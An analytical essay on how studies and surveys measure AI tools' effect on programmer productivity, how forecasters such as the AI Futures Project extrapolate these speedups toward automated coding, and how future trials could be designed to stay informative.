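*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, May 2026) combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

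Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions of software that reach users, rose by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues think people's work in reviewing, combining and publishing code limits the gain. The new apps may also be worse, or users may be slow to find them.

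To check whether these gains came from developers adopting tools during busy spells, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. The effect of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, faded, but Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but the estimates for the AI tools could be too high by a similar amount. An error of that size would be small relative to the 180% estimate but large relative to the 40% one.

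A forecaster can use this study to estimate how much of the time saved on code turns into software that people can use. The agents that work alongside developers raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. On a log scale, the gain in releases was a little over a third of the gain in pull requests (0.18 versus 0.50). Applying the same ratio, also on a log scale, to METR's extrapolated 2.4x gain would leave about 1.4x. This is only a rough guide, because the release figure comes from the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool.

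Kwa (2026) finds that useful output rises less than the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line was as good as before, standard economic models all give a gain above 2x in a researcher's total output, though the assumption about quality may not hold.

Demirer and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues about why the gains grow. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on commits fell and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's strongest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice. This has some support, since early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such growth. But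 autocomplete takes little learning, and the invented release at He's company is a reason not to trust the timing of a single jump. If better models are the cause, the forecaster should shift the estimate for anyone who has the new tools, but if practice is the cause, only for people who have used them for months.

### What technical workers report

In METR's early-2026 survey of technical workers, the median answer on speed was 3x, compared with 1.4x to 2x on its three questions about value. METR had expected higher answers on speed than on value. The median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

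There are good reasons to doubt the reported levels. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who know how far people overestimated the effect in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

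The growth between dates may be more reliable than the levels. If respondents overstated both figures by the same factor, that factor cancels, and a rise from 1.3x to 2x is still growth of about 1.54x in a year (0.43 in natural logs). This assumption could easily fail, because respondents gave both figures in the same sitting and may remember 2025 as worse than it was. They also expected growth to slow to 1.25x over the following year, so even readers who trust the survey have a reason not to extend the 2025–26 rate.

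The table projects METR's first result forward 20 months, to December 2026, at each rate, and includes Merali's 8% a year for comparison. The projections depend on growth in output or value translating directly into time saved, which is doubtful.

| Source of the yearly change | g | Time ratio | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| Merali's business tasks | −0.08 | 1.04 | 0.97x |
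| METR's survey, 2025 to 2026 | −0.43 | 0.58 | 1.7x |
| He and colleagues, third to ninth month of use | −0.55 | 0.47 | 2.1x |
| METR's two trials, returning developers | −0.64 | 0.41 | 2.4x |

The agreement among the last three rows is only weakly reassuring, because they cover overlapping months and the same model releases, and all of them mix the effect of better models with that of more practice. Merali's figure is low partly because his tasks were short and his participants used a chatbot. A forecaster with no strong view might take g as −0.4 with a standard error of 0.25. That gives a speedup of 1.6x, with a range from 0.7x to 3.8x, so a slowdown is still possible but is no longer the best guess.

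### The order of adjustments

When several adjustments apply, this order avoids most mistakes:

1. Convert every result to the same quantity and unit, preferably the log of the time ratio.
2. Correct each study for its own faults, such as withheld tasks or unrecorded time.
3. Adjust for differences in people, practice and type of work.
4. Shift the result from the date of the trial to the date of the question.
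5. Convert time saved into output or value, if the question is about those.
6. Widen the range for anything that remains.

Adjustments are additive on a log scale, so their order wouldn't matter if each were a fixed number. Order matters here because the forecaster estimates the trend, g, by comparing studies. Any error left in METR's follow-up almost triples when she extrapolates to December 2026, so she should correct the follow-up before fitting the trend.

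Converting the gain to value comes late because it shrinks whatever gain the earlier steps produce. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example in which tasks take 80% less time when people use Claude. Under a standard economic assumption, this fivefold speedup raises total output by only around 17%, because AI affects a small share of the work. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high.

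The biggest risk in a chain of adjustments like this is counting the same correction twice. Suppose the forecaster extends the line through METR's two trials and gets 2.4x. She then multiplies by 1.32 to allow for practice, because He and colleagues found that gains grew from 1.51x after three months of use to 1.99x after nine, and gets 3.2x. But the returning developers had several more months of experience with AI by the follow-up, so that line already includes some of the benefit of practice.

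A forecaster can make the same mistake with selection. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analysis of the follow-up data, estimates a 20% time saving that already allows for missing tasks and developers. Using that estimate in the extrapolation instead of the raw 6% raises the December 2026 speedup from 1.7x to 2.6x. A forecaster who raises the speedup further because METR calls its own figure a likely lower bound has allowed for the missing tasks twice.

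Corrections that reduce the estimate can also overlap. METR's time ratio already includes time developers spent on changes reviewers requested. The drop from commits to releases in Demirer's data also covers that stage, so only the drop from pull requests to releases should be applied to METR's figure. Newer studies need a smaller adjustment for growth. The 1.46x at He's company describes April 2026, so bringing it to December takes eight months of growth instead of 20.

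The forecaster can double-count uncertainty in the same way. If she gives METR's first trial a weight of 0.25 because the tools are old, and then adds a variance for the yearly change, she has allowed for the tools' age twice. The weight should cover only uncertainty that g doesn't, such as the chance that 16 maintainers of famous codebases were a poor sample of developers even in 2025.

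## How AI forecasters have used trial results

To predict when AI will automate programming, forecasters need to know how much it speeds programmers up today and how fast that speedup is growing. METR's trials provide evidence on the first question, but the forecasters who cite them have mostly treated the results as a lower limit and based their best guesses on other sources.

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, explained how it uses the trials in an August 2026 update. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead tried to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, but they now give the most weight to coding speedup.

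### A floor of 1.04x and a guess of 2x

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI currently makes engineers at the leading AI companies twice as fast at coding. He treats 1.04x, the result for new recruits in METR's follow-up trial, as roughly a lower bound because METR thinks the trial missed people who expected AI to help them most (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

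Kokotajlo bases his 2x estimate partly on two figures that raised it. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and Kokotajlo presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher. His 2x happens to be the midpoint between 1.04x and 4x on a log scale, though he describes it as a judgement rather than a calculation.

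The trial's statistics don't firmly establish 1.04x as a floor, because METR's interval for the new recruits includes a slowdown even before any correction for missing people. A better reason to treat it as a floor is that the recruits were open-source developers, while Kokotajlo's question is about engineers at AI companies, who have better models and more computing power. That difference probably makes 1.04x too low for his purpose.

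### The growth rule

The update's simplest forecast assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds, since a speedup of 1x means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median is that this excess doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when the speedup reaches 20x:

speedup after t months = 1 + (speedup today − 1) × 2^(t ÷ 5)

Starting at 2x, the speedup is 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20. It passes 20x in the twenty-second month. Solving for the waiting time gives:

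months to 20x = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (speedup today − 1))

The table shows the wait from different starting points. The middle column uses Kokotajlo's doubling time. The project derived the 3.5-month doubling time from staff surveys, and the seven-month one is a slower pace for comparison.

| Speedup today | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (Kokotajlo's floor) | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
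| 1.2x (METR's returning developers) | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 1.7x (Greenblatt) | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's median) | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 9 | 13 | 19 |

Starting in August 2026, a value of 2x reaches the threshold in about May 2028 and a value of 1.04x in about April 2030. The excess over 1x is 25 times as large in the first case, but the dates are less than two years apart because each halving of the excess adds one doubling time. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has little reason to worry whether METR's number should have been 1.1x or 1.3x. The doubling time matters more, since an error in it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

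The midpoint of the follow-up's data was also probably around November 2025, which would make the results about nine months old by August. Nine months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate multiplies the excess over 1x by about 3.5, which turns 1.04x into 1.14x and 1.2x into 1.7x. So if the rule is right, the returning developers' result agrees with Greenblatt's estimate, and the present-day floor should be a little higher than the one Kokotajlo uses.

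### Starting from a slowdown

The rule doesn't work for METR's first trial. The trial's speedup of 0.84x makes the excess −0.16. Doubling that every five months gives a speedup of 0.68x after five months, 0.36x after ten, and a meaningless negative number by 15. Any other value in METR's confidence interval would also eventually give a negative speedup, because the whole interval lies below 1x.

A rule that repeatedly doubles the excess of the speedup over 1x needs a positive starting value, and METR's trials provide one only from late 2025 onwards. A forecaster can reasonably argue that tools people are free to ignore shouldn't slow anyone down for long, so the true long-run speedup in 2025 was at least 1x. But starting from 1x gives an excess of zero, which stays at zero however often it doubles.

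This also makes the table less useful to a sceptic. Someone who starts from 1.04x because she trusts trials over surveys has rejected much of the evidence for the five-month doubling time, which comes largely from surveys. She can't calculate a doubling time from METR's two trials instead, because no number of doublings turns −0.16 into 0.04. The table's 44-month figure therefore relies on a growth rate she doesn't believe, even though she accepts its starting point.

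A rule in which the natural logarithm of the speedup grows at a steady rate can be used even when AI initially slows developers down. METR's results for returning developers imply a rate of 0.64 a year, at which going from 2x to 20x takes about 43 months, twice as long as under Kokotajlo's rule. Choosing between the two formulas therefore moves the date about as much as choosing between his median and his floor.

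### Staff surveys and the growth rate

The project's evidence for fast growth is that Anthropic employees reported 1.25x around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. Mythos Preview was well above the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, so the forecasters replaced the seven months with the time the usual trend would have taken to reach it, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth is slower.

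According to the update, employees are probably biased towards overestimating the speedup. Kokotajlo replies that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. His case is stronger than that, because a constant exaggeration would have hidden some of the growth. If staff overstated both the 1.25x and 4x speedups by 20%, the true values were 1.04x and 3.33x, and the gain above 1x grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold.

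The two surveys may not be comparable, however. The 1.25x is a median among people selected for being in the top 30 for Claude Code use, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. A change in who answered, or in how they understood the question, could account for part of the rise. Kokotajlo seems to discount the later survey much more heavily. Going from 1.25x in September 2025 to his 2x in August 2026 means the speedup above 1x doubles twice in 11 months, or once every five and a half months. That is close to the rate he chose, and it amounts to accepting the first survey's figure and halving the second survey's 4x.

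METR (2026) was more critical of similar evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Forecasters have found it easier to keep using this lesson from the first trial than the 19% figure.

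### Why the project prefers speedup anyway

Lifland and his colleagues moved away from time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the forecast. The forecasters think it's easier to say what speedup corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they expect a plain exponential to fit the excess speedup better than it fits time horizons. They admit that time horizons are easier to measure.

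The 20x threshold follows from the definition. A company that gave up AI at that point would keep a twentieth of its coding output, so it would rather give up its engineers if AIs alone could produce more than that. One commenter objected that a tool could make programmers 20 times faster and still be useless without them. The fuller version of the project's model tries to address this by estimating the range of coding tasks AIs can do at each level of capability, and puts the median threshold at 32x. Kokotajlo lowers this to 20x because AIs can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Moving from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast.

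Forecasts based on coding speedup, time horizons and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple speedup model before choosing his numbers for it.

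### Kwa's estimate from code output

In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate the speedup at Anthropic without a trial or a survey. He began with the company's reported eightfold rise in merged code per person and asked how much more research it implies.

His simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else. If researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and code output has risen by a factor of M, their total output rises by a factor of M^β. With β at one half and M at 8, the result is √8, or about 2.83. The model assumes that AI helps only with code.

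The obvious objection is that the answer should depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which is low when the two kinds of work need each other and high when either will do. Kwa found that it hardly matters here:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
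|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When coding and other work need each other, researchers spend less of their time on coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then take an enormous speedup, which would free up most of their coding time. When coding can replace other work, researchers spend more time on it, so a modest speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold rise in code output, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence. For other increases in output, the result would depend more on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

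The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the code is comparable. To check it, Kwa used data from METR's first trial and found that developers' finished changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. The estimate comes from only ten developers, using models that were old by 2026. Adjusting for its middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, this lowers the researcher speedup to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa still estimates a speedup of about 2.5x. He points out that code per person jumped from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when most code was already AI-written, so wordier code can't explain much of the jump.

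Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agreed that a twofold speedup for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which Kwa's formula converts to a speedup of about 1.6x. A commenter under Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong described a similar pattern in product development: easier coding lets a team test more ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before. If research works this way, the formula would be wrong even after correcting for wordiness.

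### The November reversal

In November 2026 the forecasters changed their minds substantially, but a field trial had little influence on the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

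Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named the METR report as the biggest single reason. They were now forecasting the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

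They read METR's figures as a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching at least 1.7x by November.

A 1.7x pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. Kwa quotes a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace rises with researcher speedup to the power 0.55 if computing power stays fixed. A pace of 1.7x then requires a researcher speedup of about 2.6x, close to the 2.5x Kwa had inferred in July from code. The formula also helps to reconcile Greenblatt's own numbers, since his 1.7x researcher speedup gives a pace of about 1.3x. That is the top of the 1.15x to 1.3x range he had expected for 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

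The same formula is a reason to distrust Anthropic's staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months before. A 12x speedup would give a pace of almost 4x, above the top of METR's range. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. With a 12x speedup, August's growth rule would imply an Automated Coder within four months.

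Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported speedups as one of several methods, and warned that the reports may be too optimistic. That method gave a date of mid-2028, later than the others. Extending the recent rate of progress in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, gave the second half of 2027. The self-reports therefore did not make the forecast earlier.

The forecast moved earlier mainly because of a benchmark trend, which has its own problems. METR acknowledges that the index behind the trend covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that models'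 time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. If companies are improving their models fastest on work that benchmarks can grade, an index of such work could grow twice as fast while usefulness on other work rises more slowly.

### Forecasters who give real work more weight

Greenblatt also thinks time horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite, and he doesn't see the gap growing quickly. With horizons doubling about every 128 days, a constant gap of that size amounts to a delay of four to seven months. A reader might infer a much larger gap from METR's first trial, where tools that looked capable on benchmarks slowed people down.

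The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected smaller speedups to AI research before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

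A critic writing in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected to how the group had graded *AI 2027* against events. Overall, progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the speedup of AI research was only 17% of the predicted level. The critic thought the overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's creators replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue suggests that customers find the tools useful, but not necessarily that the tools make them faster.

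The group also attributed part of the low speedup score in August to a wrong starting point rather than slow growth, because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. By November it put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Because the measure went from furthest behind to ahead in three months, it is a poor basis for a firm forecast in either direction.

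Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks the update went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He criticises people for reacting so strongly to the exact points on one company's benchmark graph when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. The Second Thoughts critic wants less weight on benchmarks because they don't capture real work, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated earlier on the evidence they already had.

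### A new result that the growth rule can't use

METR returned to randomised evidence on 30 November with *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup from the change of model alone.

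This growth is faster than Kokotajlo's rule implies. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 by mid-July. Working back from a 2x speedup in August, the rule gives a rise from about 1.4x to 1.9x over those months, an improvement of only 1.3x. But the pilot used one task, and the speed of a script is easy to measure. Greenblatt finds models furthest ahead on this kind of work. METR also reviews such notes less than its main research.

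The pilot can't provide the rule's starting point either, because nobody in it worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 made them 2.2 times as fast, and the excess over working alone doubled about two and a half times. If Opus 4.6 already made them three times as fast, Fable 5 made them 5.4 times as fast, and the excess doubled only slightly more than once. Both cases fit the measured 1.8x speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, but the growth rule produces very different forecasts from them.

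## Designing trials whose results stay useful longer

METR's pilot compared two models with each other, and its 2025 trial compared work with and without AI. Readers need both comparisons to estimate the effect of a newer model, and researchers can plan for both before recruiting participants. Each design choice that keeps results useful longer makes a trial more expensive, less realistic or less precise.

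### Freezing the model or letting it change

Researchers can fix one model version for the whole study or let participants use whatever the company currently offers. With a fixed version, everyone gets the same tool and readers know which system the result describes. Fixing the version usually requires the developer's cooperation. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label both the model and the settings around it. But a fixed model becomes outdated, and in a year-long study participants may have a tool they would no longer choose.

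METR let the AI tools change during its 2025 trial. This suits an employer who wants to know the effect of giving staff up-to-date tools for several months, but timing can distort the result. METR's developers chose the order of their tasks, so someone could have saved the AI-allowed ones until a better model came out. Randomizing a few tasks at a time limits this problem. If researchers also record the model version and date for every task, they can check whether the effect changed after an update, provided there are enough tasks before and after it.

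Freezing the AI tool's version makes more sense for a short study or a question about one model's safety. For a workplace trial that runs for months, a tool that changes during the trial, with each change logged, is usually closer to what the employer would buy.

### Several model generations in one trial

A trial can randomly assign tasks to no AI, an older model or a newer one. The same people then do similar work in the same months, so differences in pay, practice and recruitment can't explain a gap between the two models' results. Merali's experiments compared 13 models in this way, though on short tasks. Developers may dislike being given an old model, but probably less than having no AI at all.

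Running an older and a newer model in the same harness (the software around the model) isolates the effect of the model, but the newer model may work best with newer software. Researchers who want to measure the effect of upgrading the whole product should give each model the harness its users would have, though they then can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

Including several models in a trial also helps estimate the effects of future models. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what an old trial can reveal about an untested model, using medical tools such as sepsis alarms. Suppose the alarm in the trial sounds when a patient's risk score passes 80, and the next version sounds at 70. No trial patient with a score between 70 and 80 had an alarm. If these patients make up 10% of the total, anywhere from none to all of them might survive with one,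 so the estimate of overall survival with the new version spans ten percentage points.

Trust is the other obstacle, because staff may ignore a correct alarm from a system that often raises false ones. Chen and Oberst assume that, when two models give the same output, patients do at least as well with the more accurate model. Testing this assumption requires a trial with at least two models of different accuracy, so that researchers can compare outcomes among patients for whom both models gave the same output. Such a trial also leaves fewer unobserved combinations of patient and output. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models at once.

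### Repeated trials and phased rollouts

Repeating a small trial after each major release would show how the effect changes over time, but one of Paskov's interviewees points out that each repeat needs a new group of participants. Researchers would also have to choose in advance which releases count as major, because models come out too often to repeat the trial for every one. Anthropic alone released a model about every seven weeks on average between May 2025 and mid-July 2026.

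If each repeat trial includes the model from the previous one, the results can be linked. One trial compares models A and B, the next compares B and C, and adding the two differences in log time gives the difference between A and C. The participants can change between trials, as long as the gap between two models is about the same for each group. Errors build up with each link, so if each comparison has a standard error of 0.07, the total after four comparisons has a standard error of 0.14.

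Companies can produce similar evidence while introducing a tool, since they often can't give it to everybody at once. One of Paskov's interviewees calls these phased rollouts an underused opportunity for researchers. When something unrelated to people's work, such as a shortage of trainers, decides who gets the tool first, the rollout is a natural experiment. A random order, which the electronics manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study used, is better still and takes little extra effort if the company has to phase the rollout anyway.

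The same method could work for upgrades. At the company that He and colleagues studied, half the teams could have received each new model a month before the rest. This would have given the study the comparison it lacked without anyone giving up AI. But the later teams would still pick up tips from their colleagues, and a month may be too short to learn a new tool. Company records tend to count pull requests instead of time. A staggered upgrade also measures only what the new model adds over the old one, so a forecaster still needs an estimate of the old one's effect.

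### METR's six alternatives

After refusals and withheld tasks undermined its follow-up, METR listed six other ways to measure AI's effect on developers. It explicitly named a weakness only for questionnaires and for randomizing developers rather than tasks. Becker and colleagues had already criticised the methods behind three of the others in their earlier paper.

| Alternative | What it involves | Weakness |
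|---|---|---|
| More intensive experiments | Shorter studies, possibly at higher pay, so that more people comply | METR names none, but higher pay costs more and participants get little time to learn |
| Observational data | Public code records and transcripts of work with AI | Becker and colleagues: code counts can rise without more work getting done |
| Questionnaires | Carefully worded surveys combined with studies of how people spend their time | METR: people's guesses about working without AI are hard to interpret and may be biased |
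| Fixed-task experiments | Researchers set a task, and people do it with or without AI | Becker and colleagues: set tasks tend to be self-contained and need little background knowledge |
| Evaluations | AI agents do tasks by themselves | Becker and colleagues: automatic scoring misses many important abilities |
| Developer-level experiments | Each person uses AI for every task or for none | METR: more developers may refuse, and the result is less precise |

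Randomizing people instead of tasks removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, because each developer already knows whether she will have AI. But it can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose METR had randomized its 16 developers instead of their 246 tasks, and that developers' speeds differed by a standard deviation of 0.3 in log time, even after adjusting for their forecasts. The standard error would have risen from 0.079 to about 0.17, and the 95% interval around a time ratio of 1.19 would have run from 0.85 to 1.66.

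People assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. One of Paskov's interviewees expects more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group can't easily get the drug. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, or let people admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

Short, intensive studies can reduce refusals to work without AI. A developer who won't give up AI for half of her work over several months might do so for a well-paid week. The model is also less likely to change during a week. But few developers would spend hours writing project instructions for an agent they will use for only a week, so unless the researchers do the setup, the study will measure people who have barely configured their tools.

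Fixed tasks prevent participants from choosing work that suits AI or avoids it. They also make repeat trials easier to compare, because the list doesn't change as people's habits do. But the list can become unrepresentative as people take on new kinds of work, and a model may have seen published tasks in training. The same participant also can't do the same task twice. Researchers therefore need a large private supply of tasks of similar difficulty, which is expensive for a single team. Paskov's interviewees suggest that several organisations should contribute to a shared library, and that researchers should ask experts and decision-makers before a study how well its tasks represent real work.

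A combined design would give each participant some fixed tasks and some from her own work. Repeating the fixed tasks each year would let researchers compare results across trials, and the participants' own tasks would show whether the fixed ones still resemble their jobs.

### Reusing participants from an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE that avoids starting from scratch with every new model. It applies to models that sort patients into high and low risk. In the main example, a model reads mammograms and flags women at high risk of cancer, and researchers randomly assign the flagged women to an extra MRI scan or to standard care.

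Suppose a trial has tested an old model and a better one now exists. Researchers can run the new model on the old trial's mammograms. If both models flag a woman, her treatment would have been the same under either, so her result can count towards the new trial. Researchers then recruit mainly women whom only the new model flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags, the effect of the MRI scan on the new high-risk group is

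effect = c × effect in patients whom both models flag + (1 − c) × effect in patients whom only the new model flags

When the two trials are the same size and the models flag equal numbers of patients, the number of new participants falls from N to (1 − c) × N.

Nercessian and colleagues estimated how much a trial of Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk, could save by reusing participants from a trial of an earlier model by the same team. When each model flagged the 5% of mammograms it rated highest risk, the earlier model flagged 46.6% of the ones Mirai did. A conventional trial of Mirai would need 20,392 women. Reusing 9,503 from a completed trial of the earlier model would leave 10,889 to recruit and save about $2.85 million by avoiding 1,901 MRI scans. The earlier trial was simulated, so these savings are projections. They also depend on how similar the models are. A model trained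 to judge breast density instead of cancer risk flagged only 2.5% of the mammograms Mirai did.

The method assumes that patients in the old trial would have had the same results in the new one. This assumption can fail when care changes. If more high-risk women now take a preventive drug, fewer will develop cancer, and the old data will overstate how many cases a new trial should expect. The method also assumes that doctors follow the model's advice equally closely in both trials.

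BRIDGE wouldn't work for a coding agent as it stands. A risk model gives a yes or no on an existing mammogram, but two coding agents will rarely write the same code, and the developer's next request depends on the last answer. Researchers could count two pieces of code as equal if both pass the same tests, but the developer's time also depends on how easy the code is to read and how long she waited for it. The design could suit tools that give one short verdict on a fixed input, such as a system that sorts customer complaints.

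The data most worth reusing from a trial of an open-ended tool are the results from tasks people did without AI, because no model affected them. In a fixed-task trial, unaided completion times from 2026 could form part of the comparison group in 2028, when it may be even harder to recruit people to work without AI. Researchers would need to show that the new participants resemble the old ones and that unaided skills haven't changed, perhaps by having a few new participants repeat some of the unaided tasks. METR's 110 AI-disallowed tasks from 2025 are much less suitable, because each came from one developer's own list.

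### How large a repeat has to be

Measuring a change between two trials takes far more data than measuring an effect once. In METR's first trial, 246 tasks gave a standard error of 0.079 for the log time ratio. If the squared standard error shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks, the number needed in each of two waves is

tasks per wave = 2 × 246 × 0.079² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ shift²

The factor of 2 is there because both waves contribute error. The 1.96 is the cut-off for a conventional 5% significance test, and adding 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing that test when the shift is real. Detecting a shift of 0.2, which would take the time ratio from 1.19 to 0.97, requires about 600 tasks per wave.

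| Shift in log time ratio | Time ratio falls from 1.19 to | Tasks per wave, 5% test | Tasks per wave, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 2,400 | 4,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 600 | 1,020 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 270 | 450 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 150 | 260 |

The last column uses the stricter test that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects. At two hours each, 600 tasks take 1,200 hours. That costs $180,000 a wave at METR's original pay rate of $150 an hour, or $60,000 at $50 an hour.

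Even an infinitely large repeat of METR's 2025 trial would have 80% power only for shifts of about 0.22 or more, because of the error in the original result. Researchers who plan to measure change therefore need a large enough first trial.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two models takes about 300 tasks if they are tested side by side, 150 with each model, compared with 1,200 if they are tested in two waves. Two waves need more tasks because each has to estimate the gap between working with and without AI, and the comparison then subtracts one uncertain gap from the other. For the same reason, the guidelines advise about four times as many participants for testing whether an effect differs between groups as for testing the effect itself. Adding 150 tasks without AI to the side-by-side test, for a total of 450, would also let researchers compare both models with unaided work.

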